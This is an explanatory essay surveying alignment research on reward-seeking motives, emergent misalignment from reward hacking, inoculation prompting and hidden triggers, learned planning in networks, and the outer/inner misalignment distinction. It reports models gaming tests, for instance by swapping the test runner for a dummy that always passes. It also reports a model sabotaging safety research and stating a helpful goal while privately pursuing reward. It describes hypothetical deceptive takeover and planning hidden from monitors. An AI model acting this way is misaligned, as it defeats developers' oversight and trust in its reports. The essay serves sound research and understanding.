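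The essay also treats the number of possible goals as a consideration in favour of schemers, because there are vastly more possible long-term goals than ways to seek reward, and nearly all of those goals would lead to scheming. One commenter replied that counting arguments are invalid unless they rest on how neural networks learn. This seems right, because the number of goals is informative only alongside some estimate of how likely training is to reach each one. If each of 1,000 scheming goals has a one-in-a-million chance of arising, their combined chance is 0.1%, less than that of a single motive with a 1% chance.

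By the essay's own account, its definition of a motive fits any behaviour, as does a behavioural objective. This lets the same graph cover goals, rules and reflexes, but it also means the model predicts nothing about a new situation until someone specifies particular motives and how likely each was to begin with.

The essay's most serious omission is probably reflection. Oliver Habryka commented that he expected an AI's thinking about its own aims to be one of the main influences on those aims as systems become more capable. Such thinking might change a motive without any reward for the change. In May 2026 Mallen agreed that the essay should have made this limitation clearer, and said that reflection and deliberation might even be the dominant cause of AI motives. Mallen also expects culture to matter for AI systems, as it does for people, once the systems can work coherently for long enough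 to pass ideas on.

Redwood Research describes how one copy of a reward-seeking model might adopt a long-term goal, perhaps because someone gave it an unusually ambitious task, and then spread the goal to other copies through shared memory. The goal might need to arise only once. A model's motives on release would then be a poor guide to its motives months later, however carefully its developers had analysed the training.

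### When learned cheating spreads

The essay also assumes that we can tell what rewarding an action will strengthen. Experiments suggest that rewarding the same action can strengthen quite different things, depending on how the model understands the action.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). This spread from a narrow fault to broad misconduct is called *emergent misalignment*. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that it can also occur when a model learns to cheat during reinforcement learning.

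*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) explains the design of the Anthropic team's experiment. The team first taught a model about several cheats, either by training it on documents that described them or by giving hints in the prompt. It then trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the cheats could work, and finally tested it in situations unrelated to the training.

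The model cheated, and its misconduct spread to sabotage and cooperation with malicious people. Owain Evans, who directs the research organisation Truthful AI, described two of the findings to Qureshi (2026). When staff used the model on a real codebase for safety research, it tried to sabotage the research. When someone asked about its goals, it wrote in its private reasoning that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible, then answered that its goal was to be helpful.

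The team then gave the model ordinary safety training, mostly on chat-like prompts. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the misconduct disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent. In the terms of the selection model, this looks like a patchwork in which safety training changed the motives active in conversation but left many of those active in agentic work.

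Inoculation prompting, or telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable, worked better. The model still learned to cheat, but its wider misconduct fell by 75–90% on tests without the prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that pretraining links cheating with bad character, and that permission breaks the link. If so, cheating against instructions would strengthen patterns associated with a dishonest assistant, whereas an obedient assistant could cheat with permission.

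### Attempts to reproduce the result

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced both the spread and the remedy with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They made the tests for 103 coding problems incorrect, so the model had to cheat to pass. The prompt described the possible cheats, such as ending the program before any test ran. They then measured misconduct on ten scales. In one scenario, a trading assistant can gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking financial rules.

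Without inoculation, the models that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36 for overall misconduct, clearly higher than models that hadn't. Models inoculated with the added line "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" still learned to cheat, but their misconduct was close to that of models that never had.

The researchers also tried to teach the model the same message before reinforcement learning, using about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model seemed to accept the message. It spoke well of reward hacking, defended its view in debate and approved of its own cheating. Yet after it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than with no remedy. The documents may explain part of the difference, because they raised misconduct on one test before any reinforcement learning, but the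 result held when that test was excluded.

Documents could steer the outcome when they created a new association. In another experiment, Jose and Stastny used documents to link reward hacking with particular ethical opinions, and models that learned to cheat then expressed those opinions. They conclude that overriding an existing association, such as the one between cheating and misconduct, is harder. A model's stated view of cheating was therefore a poor predictor of how learning to cheat would change the model.

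In other attempts, cheating led to less misconduct of other kinds. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute trained four open models from the Olmo 3 and gpt-oss families. With hints in the prompt, all four learned to cheat under most settings, but the wider misconduct was inconsistent. One of the worst runs, with a small Olmo model, had an average misconduct rate of 12.8% over six tests. Nearly all of that came from the scenario about framing a colleague, where the rate was 65%. A second run that differed only in its random seed had a rate of 39% on that test.

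They also compared six versions of the prompt, including some that permitted cheating. Misconduct on two tests was highest with inoculation prompts, the opposite of what Anthropic found. This is weak evidence against the technique, because each version was run only once, with a drift penalty that may itself have reduced the spread.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (June 2026), Yudelson and Ivanov reported that learning to cheat on coding tasks led to almost no wider misconduct. They trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on a varied set of these tasks, with no documents or hints about cheats. Both models learned to cheat, sometimes inventively. gpt-oss-120b often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and in some runs it replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. But scores on Anthropic's six misconduct tests stayed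 near zero, except on one test that Kimi K2.5 had also sometimes failed before training.

They also tried the reverse of inoculation on a model that had already learned to cheat, telling it that cheating was evil and that it must never do it. Cheating fell for a while and then recovered, because it still earned reward. Disobeying the warning did not make the model behave worse in other situations.

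Yudelson and Ivanov think their models mostly learned a set of cheats and a mild inclination to use them, which is close to a patchwork. In a maze task, for example, a model could find a flawed reward function by looking through the files. It exploited the flaw the few times it found it, but it usually didn't look, whereas a determined reward-seeker would have searched harder.

Højmark and colleagues found that the grader gap rose in what appear to be the same two models, steeply in gpt-oss-120b. The findings are compatible if a model can pay more attention to what graders want without working hard to exploit them.

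It is unclear why misconduct spread in some experiments and not in others. The choice of model can't be the whole explanation, since both of Yudelson and Ivanov's models did become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. Training on documents about reward hacking may link many separate tricks into one trait in the model, and link that trait to a malicious character. Training on varied tasks may have the opposite effect. Yudelson and Ivanov also acknowledge that they may not have trained their models for long enough.

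### A remedy that can hide the problem

Misconduct that disappears from the usual tests may still appear under certain prompts. Dubiński and colleagues showed this by fine-tuning GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were normal. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

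The same pattern appeared with insecure code. When insecure code made up 20% of the fine-tuning data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2% of the time if the prompt asked for answers as a Python string. Without that request, the rates never exceeded 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the data was insecure code.

Inoculation prompts can become triggers too. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on many ordinary examples and on harmless biographical facts that together identified Adolf Hitler, which were marked by a formatting instruction. When that instruction appeared in a test, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculating the model with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" mostly prevented this, but using the same sentence in a test raised the rate to nearly 100%. Even the opposite instruction,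 "Never adopt any unexpected characters", brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers.

The difference in motives may come from how much the model learns from each example. When a model is fine-tuned on a choice between two answers, the push towards the example answer is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that answer. If a bad answer has a probability of 0.01, 1 − p is 0.99. If an inoculation prompt asks for that answer and raises its probability to 0.90, 1 − p falls to 0.10. The model still learns something from the example, but much less, and it does so with the prompt present.

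This fits the team's finding that hidden misalignment was greater when the model being trained was less likely to produce the training answers itself. They trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for them. When a different model had written the training answers, repeating the prompt in a test led GPT-4.1 to give misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time. When GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, this happened 11.6% of the time, and similar or opposite prompts had no effect.

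Including written reasoning in the training examples also helped. With DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, the rate under the original prompt was 18.4% in a baseline experiment without reasoning and 3.1% with it. The reasoning may have supplied an innocent explanation for the wrong answers. Removing the reasoning but keeping its empty markers gave 6.3%, so part of the improvement seems to come from the format.

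Anthropic's reinforcement learning used both the model's own answers and written reasoning, which may be why inoculation worked so well there. Another possible reason is that cheating on code is arguably less tied to malice than a Hitler persona is. Dubiński and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, so we can't use their rates to estimate how much misconduct remains hidden in a model like Claude. But their results do show that finding no misconduct in tests without the inoculation prompt isn't enough to rule it out.

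Two later papers support the concern. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports an experiment that marked risky advice with an invented token in the prompt during fine-tuning. Afterwards, test prompts that left out the token but used similar language, such as "quarantine mode", all raised misalignment, though they had made no difference before the fine-tuning. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that prompts bring back suppressed behaviour most strongly when their internal representations are closest to the inoculation context. This similarity predicted a trigger's strength better than similarity in wording did.

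A company that used inoculation prompting could therefore search for triggers by measuring which prompts have internal representations most similar to that of the inoculation prompt. It would have no such starting point for bad data that accidentally got into training. For example, a tester who didn't know about the poisoned fish recipes would have little reason to ask the model about a fishing trip.

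## Do trained models run optimisation of their own?

Unlike a motive, which may be only a reflex, an inner optimiser has to search through options using an explicit objective. In 2019 there was no clear example of a network that had learned to do this without anyone intending it, so the case that it could happen rested on theory. Researchers have since looked inside trained networks for evidence.

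### A budget for search

Training can solve tic-tac-toe by finding a few simple rules, which the finished model only has to follow. Go has far too many positions for that, so it helps if the model works out each move from the current position. Hubinger and colleagues build a toy model of this contrast.

They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Ten bits narrow 1,024 options down to one. Training has P bits of effort to spend. It spends f(x) of them on building a model that can do x bits of search whenever it runs, and the rest on tuning the model's ready-made responses. It has to divide the tuning among N distinct situations, whereas the model can apply all of its search to whichever situation it is in. The best amount of search is therefore

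x* = argmax over x of (P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) is x². The total stops rising when 1 − 2x/N = 0, so the best x is N/2.

| Distinct situations (N) | Best search (x) | Bits per situation with search | Bits per situation without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 |

With 10 situations, search adds almost nothing. With 100 it supplies 40% of the total, and with 200 it supplies all of it, because all the training effort goes into building the search. The solution x = N/2 doesn't depend on P, so in this model extra training effort improves the responses without changing the optimal amount of search, as long as there is enough effort to build it.

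Hubinger and colleagues also argue that search can be a compact way to store complicated behaviour. A list of every turn in a long maze takes more space than a general method for finding paths. A training process that strongly favours short programs might therefore produce a general maze-solver even if it trained on only one maze. Training a model to predict people could also lead to search, since a model that represents how people pursue goals might reuse the same computation to pursue its own.

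### Does training select for search?

The toy model assumes that every situation needs a completely different response. Real situations have a lot in common, so a rule such as "don't leave the queen undefended" helps in millions of chess positions. If 100 situations need only 10 different responses, N is effectively 10 and the best x falls from 50 to 5. The model also assumes that search takes the same effort to build however many situations there are, and that bits of tuning and bits of search can be added together. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that many of their simplifications are questionable.

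A more basic objection is that the formula's "argmax" picks the best division of effort, but gradient descent never compares such divisions. It takes small steps that improve the outputs, whether these come from search or from a rule. A half-formed search algorithm may be useless, and gradient descent would then have nothing to strengthen.

Hubinger and colleagues call this problem reachability. Adding a fixed requirement to the earlier example illustrates part of it. If building any search takes 5,000 bits in addition to the x², then with 100 situations the model gets 75 bits from the earlier mixture of tuning and search, compared with 100 from tuning alone. Including search is better only when there are more than about 141 situations. Even then, a process that moves in small steps might have to use most of the 5,000 bits before search produced any benefit.

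Limits on running time also make a trained model less likely to run a search of its own, because they favour answers worked out in advance during training. Hubinger and colleagues thought that many models in 2019 would mostly be collections of well-tuned rules of thumb, since developers used far more computing power to train a model than to run it.

Pretraining may further reduce the pressure to learn planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) suggests that models learn to plan only after they have used up simpler ways of lowering the loss. In pretraining, a model predicts each word of a text that already exists. If the text says "an accountant" and the model fails to predict "an", it still sees "an" before it has to predict "accountant". In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own words, so poor preparation hurts its performance more.

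The 2019 argument therefore identifies conditions that favour search without showing that training will find it. That depends on what trained networks actually compute.

### Plans for pushing boxes

The clearest evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced DRC, a type of network that plays Sokoban very well. They didn't give it a simulator of the game or a planning program, but they designed it to repeat its computation several times before each move, which could allow it to plan.

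Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square, the probes predicted whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction, far better than probes given only the board. Together, the predictions traced routes from boxes to targets, and the routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before acting.

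A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so the researchers also tested whether changing the plans changed the agent's behaviour. They built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. It normally chose the short route. They then altered its internal activity to mark the short route as unused and to point towards the long one. The agent took the long path 90–99% of the time, depending on which layer they altered, and pushed the box the long way 56–81% of the time. Random changes of similar size worked no more than about a third of the time.

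Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out how a DRC network builds its plans in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The network has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board, and 59 of them store future movements. Erasing what these 59 had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still cut it by 41.3%, so the difference in the number of channels doesn't explain the gap.

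The network extends paths square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, a negative value spreads back along it and erases the last few steps, which lets an alternative develop. If two routes for the same box remain, the more active one suppresses the other. The researchers used this understanding to strengthen the weights that extend paths, and an agent trained on 10×10 boards then solved a 40×40 level. They also found the main parts of the mechanism in four other training runs.

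Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is an inner optimiser. The evidence that it searches is strong, but it is less clear that it has an explicit objective. Its channels contain something like a score for each route, with positive values spreading from targets and negative ones from obstacles. The training reward also subtracted 0.1 for every step, but these scores contain no measure of length. The network tends to choose shorter routes because they connect to the target first, and the researchers used this to make it choose a longer one. The preference for reaching targets is therefore at least partly explicit, while the preference for shorter routes comes from the timing of the computation. If an inner optimiser must have an explicit objective, the network is one for only part of what it does.

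### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a tree search written by programmers with a neural network that suggests moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. In positions where the network found a single best line of play, a probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

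To test whether the network used this information, they copied internal activity from a slightly altered position into the original, one square at a time. Copying the activity for squares where future moves would land had an unusually large effect on the network's choice. Cutting a single connection that carried information between the squares of a later move and an earlier one also made the network much less likely to choose the right move. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the network could process information up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines, although this varied greatly with the position.

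The network sometimes found the right move but played a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted the activity at each layer into a choice of move. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an intermediate layer had the solution but the final output was a different move. Nearly half of these solutions led to checkmate. The network solved 23,601 other puzzles that met the same selection criteria.

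The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, since the tests from the 2024 study gave similar results. However, later layers increasingly favoured safe play, while 87.3% of the solutions involved a sacrifice. When the researchers adjusted the network's activity to counteract this preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. The training objective did not cause the problem, because it would have put almost all the weight on the correct move.

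This network doesn't clearly meet the strict definition. It has a separate output that estimates who will win, which is an explicit evaluation of a position. In 97.0% of the lost puzzles, that output rated the position after the correct move above the one after the network's chosen move, so the network's choice of move didn't maximise that score. Even when researchers find look-ahead and an evaluation in the same network, they can't assume that the two work together.

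This network's training also favoured looking ahead more than most training does. The network learns from games played by the full engine, and it is trained to predict how often the engine's tree search examines each move. Learning to look ahead is more useful for imitating the results of a search than for tasks such as classifying images.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

Language models are a harder test, because they train on general text. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model completed a couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found activity representing "rabbit" at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second.

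Suppressing that activity made the model more likely to end the line with "habit" and also changed the words leading up to it, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The researchers could also make the model end a line with "green", which didn't rhyme. These interventions show that the representation influenced both the final word and the words before it. But *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) points out that the evidence covers only a few examples, and that outsiders can't reproduce it because the model is closed.

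Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference in a model's activity between lines with one rhyme sound and lines with another, then added it at a single point near the end of the first line of a couplet. The second line often ended with the new rhyme. They also removed the first line and the last word of the second, and asked the model to fill in the missing word. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line had helped set up the rhyme. They conclude that this kind of planning is universal.

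Hanna and Ameisen used a stricter test and found less planning. They count a model as planning only if its internal representation of a future word both causes it to write that word and shapes the preceding words to suit it. In the larger Qwen-3 models they tested, changing the rhyme representation produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. However, the altered lines led up to the new rhyme no better than the original lines did, so the models met the first condition but not the second.

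The evidence of planning was clearer over very short distances. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" before it writes "accountant". Of the models tested, only the one with 14 billion parameters reliably did such tasks, and suppressing its representation of the planned word made it less likely to write "an".

The location of the rhyme information may explain some of the disagreement. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, copied in activity from a couplet with a different rhyme, either at the last word of the first line or at the line break. Replacing the activity at the line break produced the new rhyme up to 63% of the time in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, even though probes could detect the rhyme there. Replacing it at the last word worked well in Qwen and Llama.

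Those two models seem to look back at the word they have to rhyme with instead of storing a plan at the line break. Changing that word can therefore change the rhyme even if the model has no plan. Maar and colleagues steered at whichever position and layer worked best, so their steering results are weaker evidence of planning than their fill-in test, which involved no steering.

Even the result for Haiku doesn't meet the strict definition. A representation of "rabbit" gives the model a target to write towards, but an objective has to rank alternatives, and the experiments don't show the model comparing several possible lines by a common score.

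### Gradient descent within a prompt

One proposed example does have an objective that can be written as a formula. Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their parameters, which is called *in-context learning*. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) argue in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can do this by running gradient descent internally.

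They trained transformers to predict the next item in synthetic sequences. Each sequence followed its own hidden rule, which the model had to work out from the items so far. In the simplest case the rule multiplies each item by an unknown number Φ, and the proposed inner process adjusts its estimate of Φ to reduce

L(Φ) = Σ ½(next item − Φ × current item)²

For the sequence 1, 2, 4 and a starting value of Φ = 0, the gradient is −(1×2 + 2×4) = −10. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.2 moves Φ to 2, so the model predicts that the next item is 8. The network's parameters don't change, because Φ exists only in the network's temporary activity.

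The researchers prove that one layer of a simplified transformer, with suitable weights, can perform exactly such a step. The proof assumes that each position holds both the current item and the previous one, and they find that the early layers of trained transformers learn to combine the two this way.

If the account is right, these small transformers meet the strict definition, since they adjust Φ to improve an explicit score. But Φ is a description of a sequence, not a plan of action. The inner objective is also a prediction error, much like the training objective, so there is little room for conflict between them. Taufeeque and colleagues make the related point that this sort of optimisation is not the behaviour of an agent.

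In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argue that even if a transformer can be given weights that make it learn in context by gradient descent, pretraining an ordinary language model may not find them. One published construction requires more than 99.99% of the entries in some weight matrices to be zero, and the matrices in the language model LLaMA-7B are far less sparse. The order of examples also affects a language model's output, whereas standard gradient descent averages over all the examples and ignores their order.

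Shen and colleagues aim part of their criticism at studies that trained models specifically to learn from lists of examples. Von Oswald and colleagues avoid that part by using ordinary next-item prediction, but their data was still synthetic. Shen and colleagues also compared learning from examples in the prompt with gradient descent in LLaMA-7B, and found that the two changed the model's outputs in different ways. An overview in *Context Collapse* (2026) still lists gradient descent alongside a rival explanation, in which the model uses the examples to infer which of many possible tasks it faces.

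### Search that developers ask for

In 2019, researchers were concerned that search might arise in models without anyone intending it. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to try an approach, check it and start again if it fails. Agents apply the same skills to longer tasks with tools. Bush and colleagues compare how their Sokoban agent revises its routes with how DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained mainly by reinforcement learning, corrects itself.

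This search is designed, even though nobody programs its steps. Conditions have also changed in ways that favour search in the toy model. A reasoning model can write down an intermediate result and use it later, which allows a much larger x. Hubinger and colleagues expected such memory to make learned search more likely. Pretraining on text in which people work through problems probably also makes search easier to learn, and a general assistant faces a very large number of situations. Developers can also set part of x directly by deciding how long a model may reason.

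Even when developers intend an agent to compare options, they don't write the objective that its search serves, which comes from training. Suppose an agent has to make a program faster. It writes three versions, times them on some test data and keeps the fastest. Throughout training, the fastest version is also the most useful, so ranking by test time and ranking by usefulness earn the same reward, as with the red doors. Later it thinks of a version that stores the answers to the test data, which ranks first by test time but last by usefulness.

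Hubinger and colleagues thought that a search written by programmers might reduce the need for a hidden search inside the network. Reasoning models, however, learn both the search procedure and its objective.

Written reasoning also makes the strict definition easier to meet. An agent that writes "I'll keep whichever version runs fastest", lists the times and chooses accordingly has searched through options using an explicit criterion, if we count its written text as part of the system. That criterion may last for only one task, unlike the fixed goal of the red-door agent. The agent may also have chosen for a reason it didn't write down, since the o3 checkpoints sometimes acted to satisfy a grader without saying so. Taufeeque and colleagues consider it unresolved whether modern agents internally optimise a goal.

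Hanna and Ameisen worry that a model could plan without writing the plan down, which could allow it to scheme without alerting anyone who reads its reasoning. They found little complex planning in Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, but those results are weak evidence about the much larger models that companies now use as agents. Their method relies on transcoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's activity into more readable parts, and few are available for large open models. A hidden goal might also never appear as a single planned word like "rabbit". Hanna and Ameisen therefore suggest starting from a broader action, such as a refusal or a recommendation, and tracing which internal representations caused it.

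## Can every failure be sorted into outer or inner?

By the 2019 definitions, a model can have an inner gap only if it is an inner optimiser, and few of the models in these experiments clearly are. In practice, researchers use "outer" and "inner" more loosely, for failures of any trained model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a similar pair of terms, *goal misspecification* and *goal misgeneralisation*. Goal misspecification occurs when the goal that a developer or user gives a model is an imperfect proxy for the intended one. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing people that they were right without making them more accurate. Goal misgeneralisation is the failure of the CoinRun agents. Researchers who sort failures into these two categories often contradict each other, and sometimes themselves.

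### One scenario, two answers

*Categorizing failures as "outer" or "inner" misalignment is often confused* (2023), a post on the Alignment Forum, opens with a quiz. In the plain version of its scenario, developers train an AI system to write pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Programmers check each one. If it is useful, they merge it and the system gets a reward. They never misjudge a pull request during training. Once deployed, the system builds "human farms", where it forces people to spend all day merging pull requests that add useless print statements.

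In the deceptive version, the training is the same and the programmers again make no mistakes. But the system realises that it is in training and writes useful pull requests to trick the programmers into thinking it is helpful, while already planning to take over the world and build the farms.

More than ten full-time alignment researchers took the post's quiz. Most called the plain version outer misalignment, and almost all called the deceptive version inner misalignment. But the deceptive version is the plain one with more detail. If the deceptive version is clearly inner misalignment, the plain version must be inner too, or at least ambiguous.

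The answers could be consistent if the researchers thought that something other than deception probably explained the plain version. One reader of the post had reasoned this way, but the author doubts that most of the group did. Alternatively, people may say "outer" when a description covers only the training, and "inner" when it covers the model's thoughts. That can't work as a classification, because in most failures the training process produces a bad model and the model then does harm.

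### What would the reward have been?

One could try to settle such cases by asking how the training objective would score the bad behaviour. Ngo (2022), in *Outer vs inner misalignment*, starts with this *score test*. Take a model that earns high reward in training and put it in a new environment without retraining it. If it behaves competently but badly, work out what the original reward function would give it. A high reward makes the failure outer, and a low reward makes it inner. (If it behaves incompetently, its abilities have failed to generalise, which is a different problem.)

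The score test works for CoinRun, where the program rewards only the coin. An agent that runs past the coin earns nothing, so its failure is inner. In the quiz, however, people gave the rewards. If the objective was how useful a programmer judges the code to be, the farms score badly and the failure is inner. If it was the chance that a programmer merges the code, the farms score very well and the failure is outer. Both objectives give the same rewards throughout training, so we can't tell from the training record which one was the real objective.

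A deeper problem is that a reward nobody computed can't have influenced the model. Suppose two companies train with the same data, random numbers and reward code, except that the second company's code has an extra line giving zero reward if anyone merges a pull request under duress. Nobody does so in training, so the two models end up with identical parameters. If both models later build farms, the failure counts as outer at the first company and inner at the second, although the models are the same. The score test is more useful for predicting the effect of further training, which would reinforce building farms at the first company and penalise it at the second.

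### Counting bad scores

The *feedback test* classifies failures only by the feedback developers gave in training. A failure is outer if they rewarded bad behaviour, and inner if their feedback was good but the model generalised badly from it. Both versions of the quiz describe inner failures by this test, because the programmers never rewarded a bad pull request.

But the test needs a definition of bad feedback. In the deceptive version, the programmers rewarded useful code that the system had written to trick them. If good feedback means rewarding only good actions taken for good reasons, those rewards were bad feedback and the failure counts as outer. *Categorizing failures* points out that looking inside a model for signs of deception would then be work on outer alignment, although researchers have traditionally called it inner alignment.

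The test also needs a threshold for how much grading error makes a failure outer. Suppose graders score a million answers and get 200 of them wrong. If any mistake makes a later failure outer, almost every real failure is outer, since real graders make mistakes. The number of mistakes is also a poor measure of their effect. If the 200 errors are random, their effects will mostly cancel out, but if they all reward the same rare trick, the model may learn it.

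Whether a reward is mistaken depends on how much it is supposed to cover. According to *On the confusion between inner and outer misalignment*, the terms "inner" and "outer" originally referred to artificial general intelligence, for which outer alignment meant writing down a reward for all of human values. For a system that only answers questions, a reward for correct answers can seem complete even though it leaves out everything else people care about. If the system then does something terrible outside its task, people will disagree about whether the omission was a flaw in the reward.

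Evan Hubinger, a co-author of the 2019 paper, now describes the terms differently. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), outer alignment is the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, and inner alignment is the problem of ensuring that models don't generalise in misaligned ways. Hubinger treats broad misconduct that grows out of reward hacking as an inner problem. Under the feedback test, it is an outer problem because it began with rewards for cheating. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) allow that both kinds of failure can occur in one case, since developers can specify a goal imperfectly and the model can also generalise badly from it.

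### Looking for the main cause

Ngo next suggests a *cause test*, which classifies a failure by whether incorrect training rewards or inductive biases were mainly responsible. One could measure this by how much developers would have had to change the rewards to prevent the failure. If correcting a few scores would have been enough, the failure is clearly outer. If the model was so strongly biased towards the behaviour that changing the rewards would hardly have helped, the failure is inner.

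But many failures have no single main cause. Suppose a bad habit appears in 40% of a model's answers when the reward is slightly biased and the training tasks are too similar, but disappears if developers fix either problem. Each cause seems responsible for the whole failure, so it makes no sense to ask which contributed more.

Whether a failure counts as outer or inner can also change as techniques improve. Developers mostly reward what a model does. If they learn to reward or penalise its internal activity too, they will be able to prevent more failures by changing the reward, so some failures that now seem inner will become outer. Ngo regards this as an advantage of the definition, because turning an inner failure into a more legible outer one is a step towards fixing it.

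For more advanced systems, Ngo prefers to define misalignment by a model's goals, meaning internal representations of outcomes that closely track how much the model values those outcomes. A model is misaligned if the goals it pursues for their own sake correlate poorly with what people want. The failure is outer to the extent that different rewards would have prevented the model from learning those goals. A model that has learned no goals is neither aligned nor misaligned, so this definition may not apply to a verbal tic.

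Ngo also considers models that keep learning while people use them. If new feedback changes a model's goals quickly, better feedback could have prevented a disaster, so the failure is outer. If the goals persist through thousands of updates, the cause must be earlier, either in the original rewards or in a strong inductive bias. The practical question is whether feedback can change the goals before the model does something irreversible. Ngo doesn't think the boundary between the two cases has to be a particular number of updates.

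### Does a reward have to describe the goal?

Alex Turner objects to the division itself. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), he criticises a plan in which developers write an objective that captures what they want, train a model with it, and get the model to care only about that objective. He thinks the first and last steps are both harder than they need to be, and possibly harder than the original problem.

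The outer half is difficult because a model whose goal is a high score has a reason to look for mistakes in the scoring. Suppose developers want diamonds, and train a model to choose plans that a grader expects to produce many diamonds. If the training succeeds completely, the model's goal is a high estimate from the grader. It will choose a plan that fools the grader over one that produces diamonds if the estimate is higher. The developers then need a grader that a very capable model can't fool with any plan it can come up with. A model whose goal was to produce diamonds would have no reason to fool the grader.

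Turner argues that a reward doesn't have to describe the goal in order to teach it. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. The trainer wouldn't want a dog that pursued lifted paws forever, but the treat helps teach it to stand. Turner makes the same point by comparing a loss function to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue it carves.

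Turner argues against the inner half by using humans as an example. The brain has circuits that reinforce behaviour, but a soldier who dives onto a grenade to save friends isn't trying to activate them. Human values are therefore inner failures relative to those circuits, and Turner thinks this is fortunate. In a medical case reported in 1986, a woman had an electrode implanted in her brain to relieve chronic pain and found that it could also give her erotic pleasure. She spent whole days using it and neglected her family and hygiene.

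The dog example refutes the idea that a good reward must fully describe the goal. The argument from people is weaker. It shows that good values can arise without inner alignment, but cruelty and greed arise in the same way, so it doesn't show that developers could rely on the process. Turner accepts that nobody can yet predict which rewards will produce which motives, and calls this the main unsolved problem. Turner also accepts that rewarding the desired result is sensible in a game like chess, where a program can check who won.

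### A plan for building AI

Many researchers who use the terms accept part of this criticism. Turner quotes Hubinger as saying that the "biggest mistake" in formulating the terms was to assume one recipe, in which developers find a loss function that matches what they want and then aim for a model that optimises for it. Turner also quotes Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who doesn't think one can look at a system and label its parts outer and inner. He mostly uses the words for a two-step strategy of developing an objective that captures well enough what people want, then building a system that adopts it.

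*Categorizing failures* similarly concludes that outer and inner alignment are best seen as one way to structure a plan for building aligned AI. If both steps succeed, the result should be good, but it doesn't follow that every bad result is the fault of exactly one step. Both may have failed, or the developers may never have followed the plan. Developers also don't have to complete both steps to be safe. They might make a model with bad goals less dangerous by restricting what it can do, without correcting the goals.

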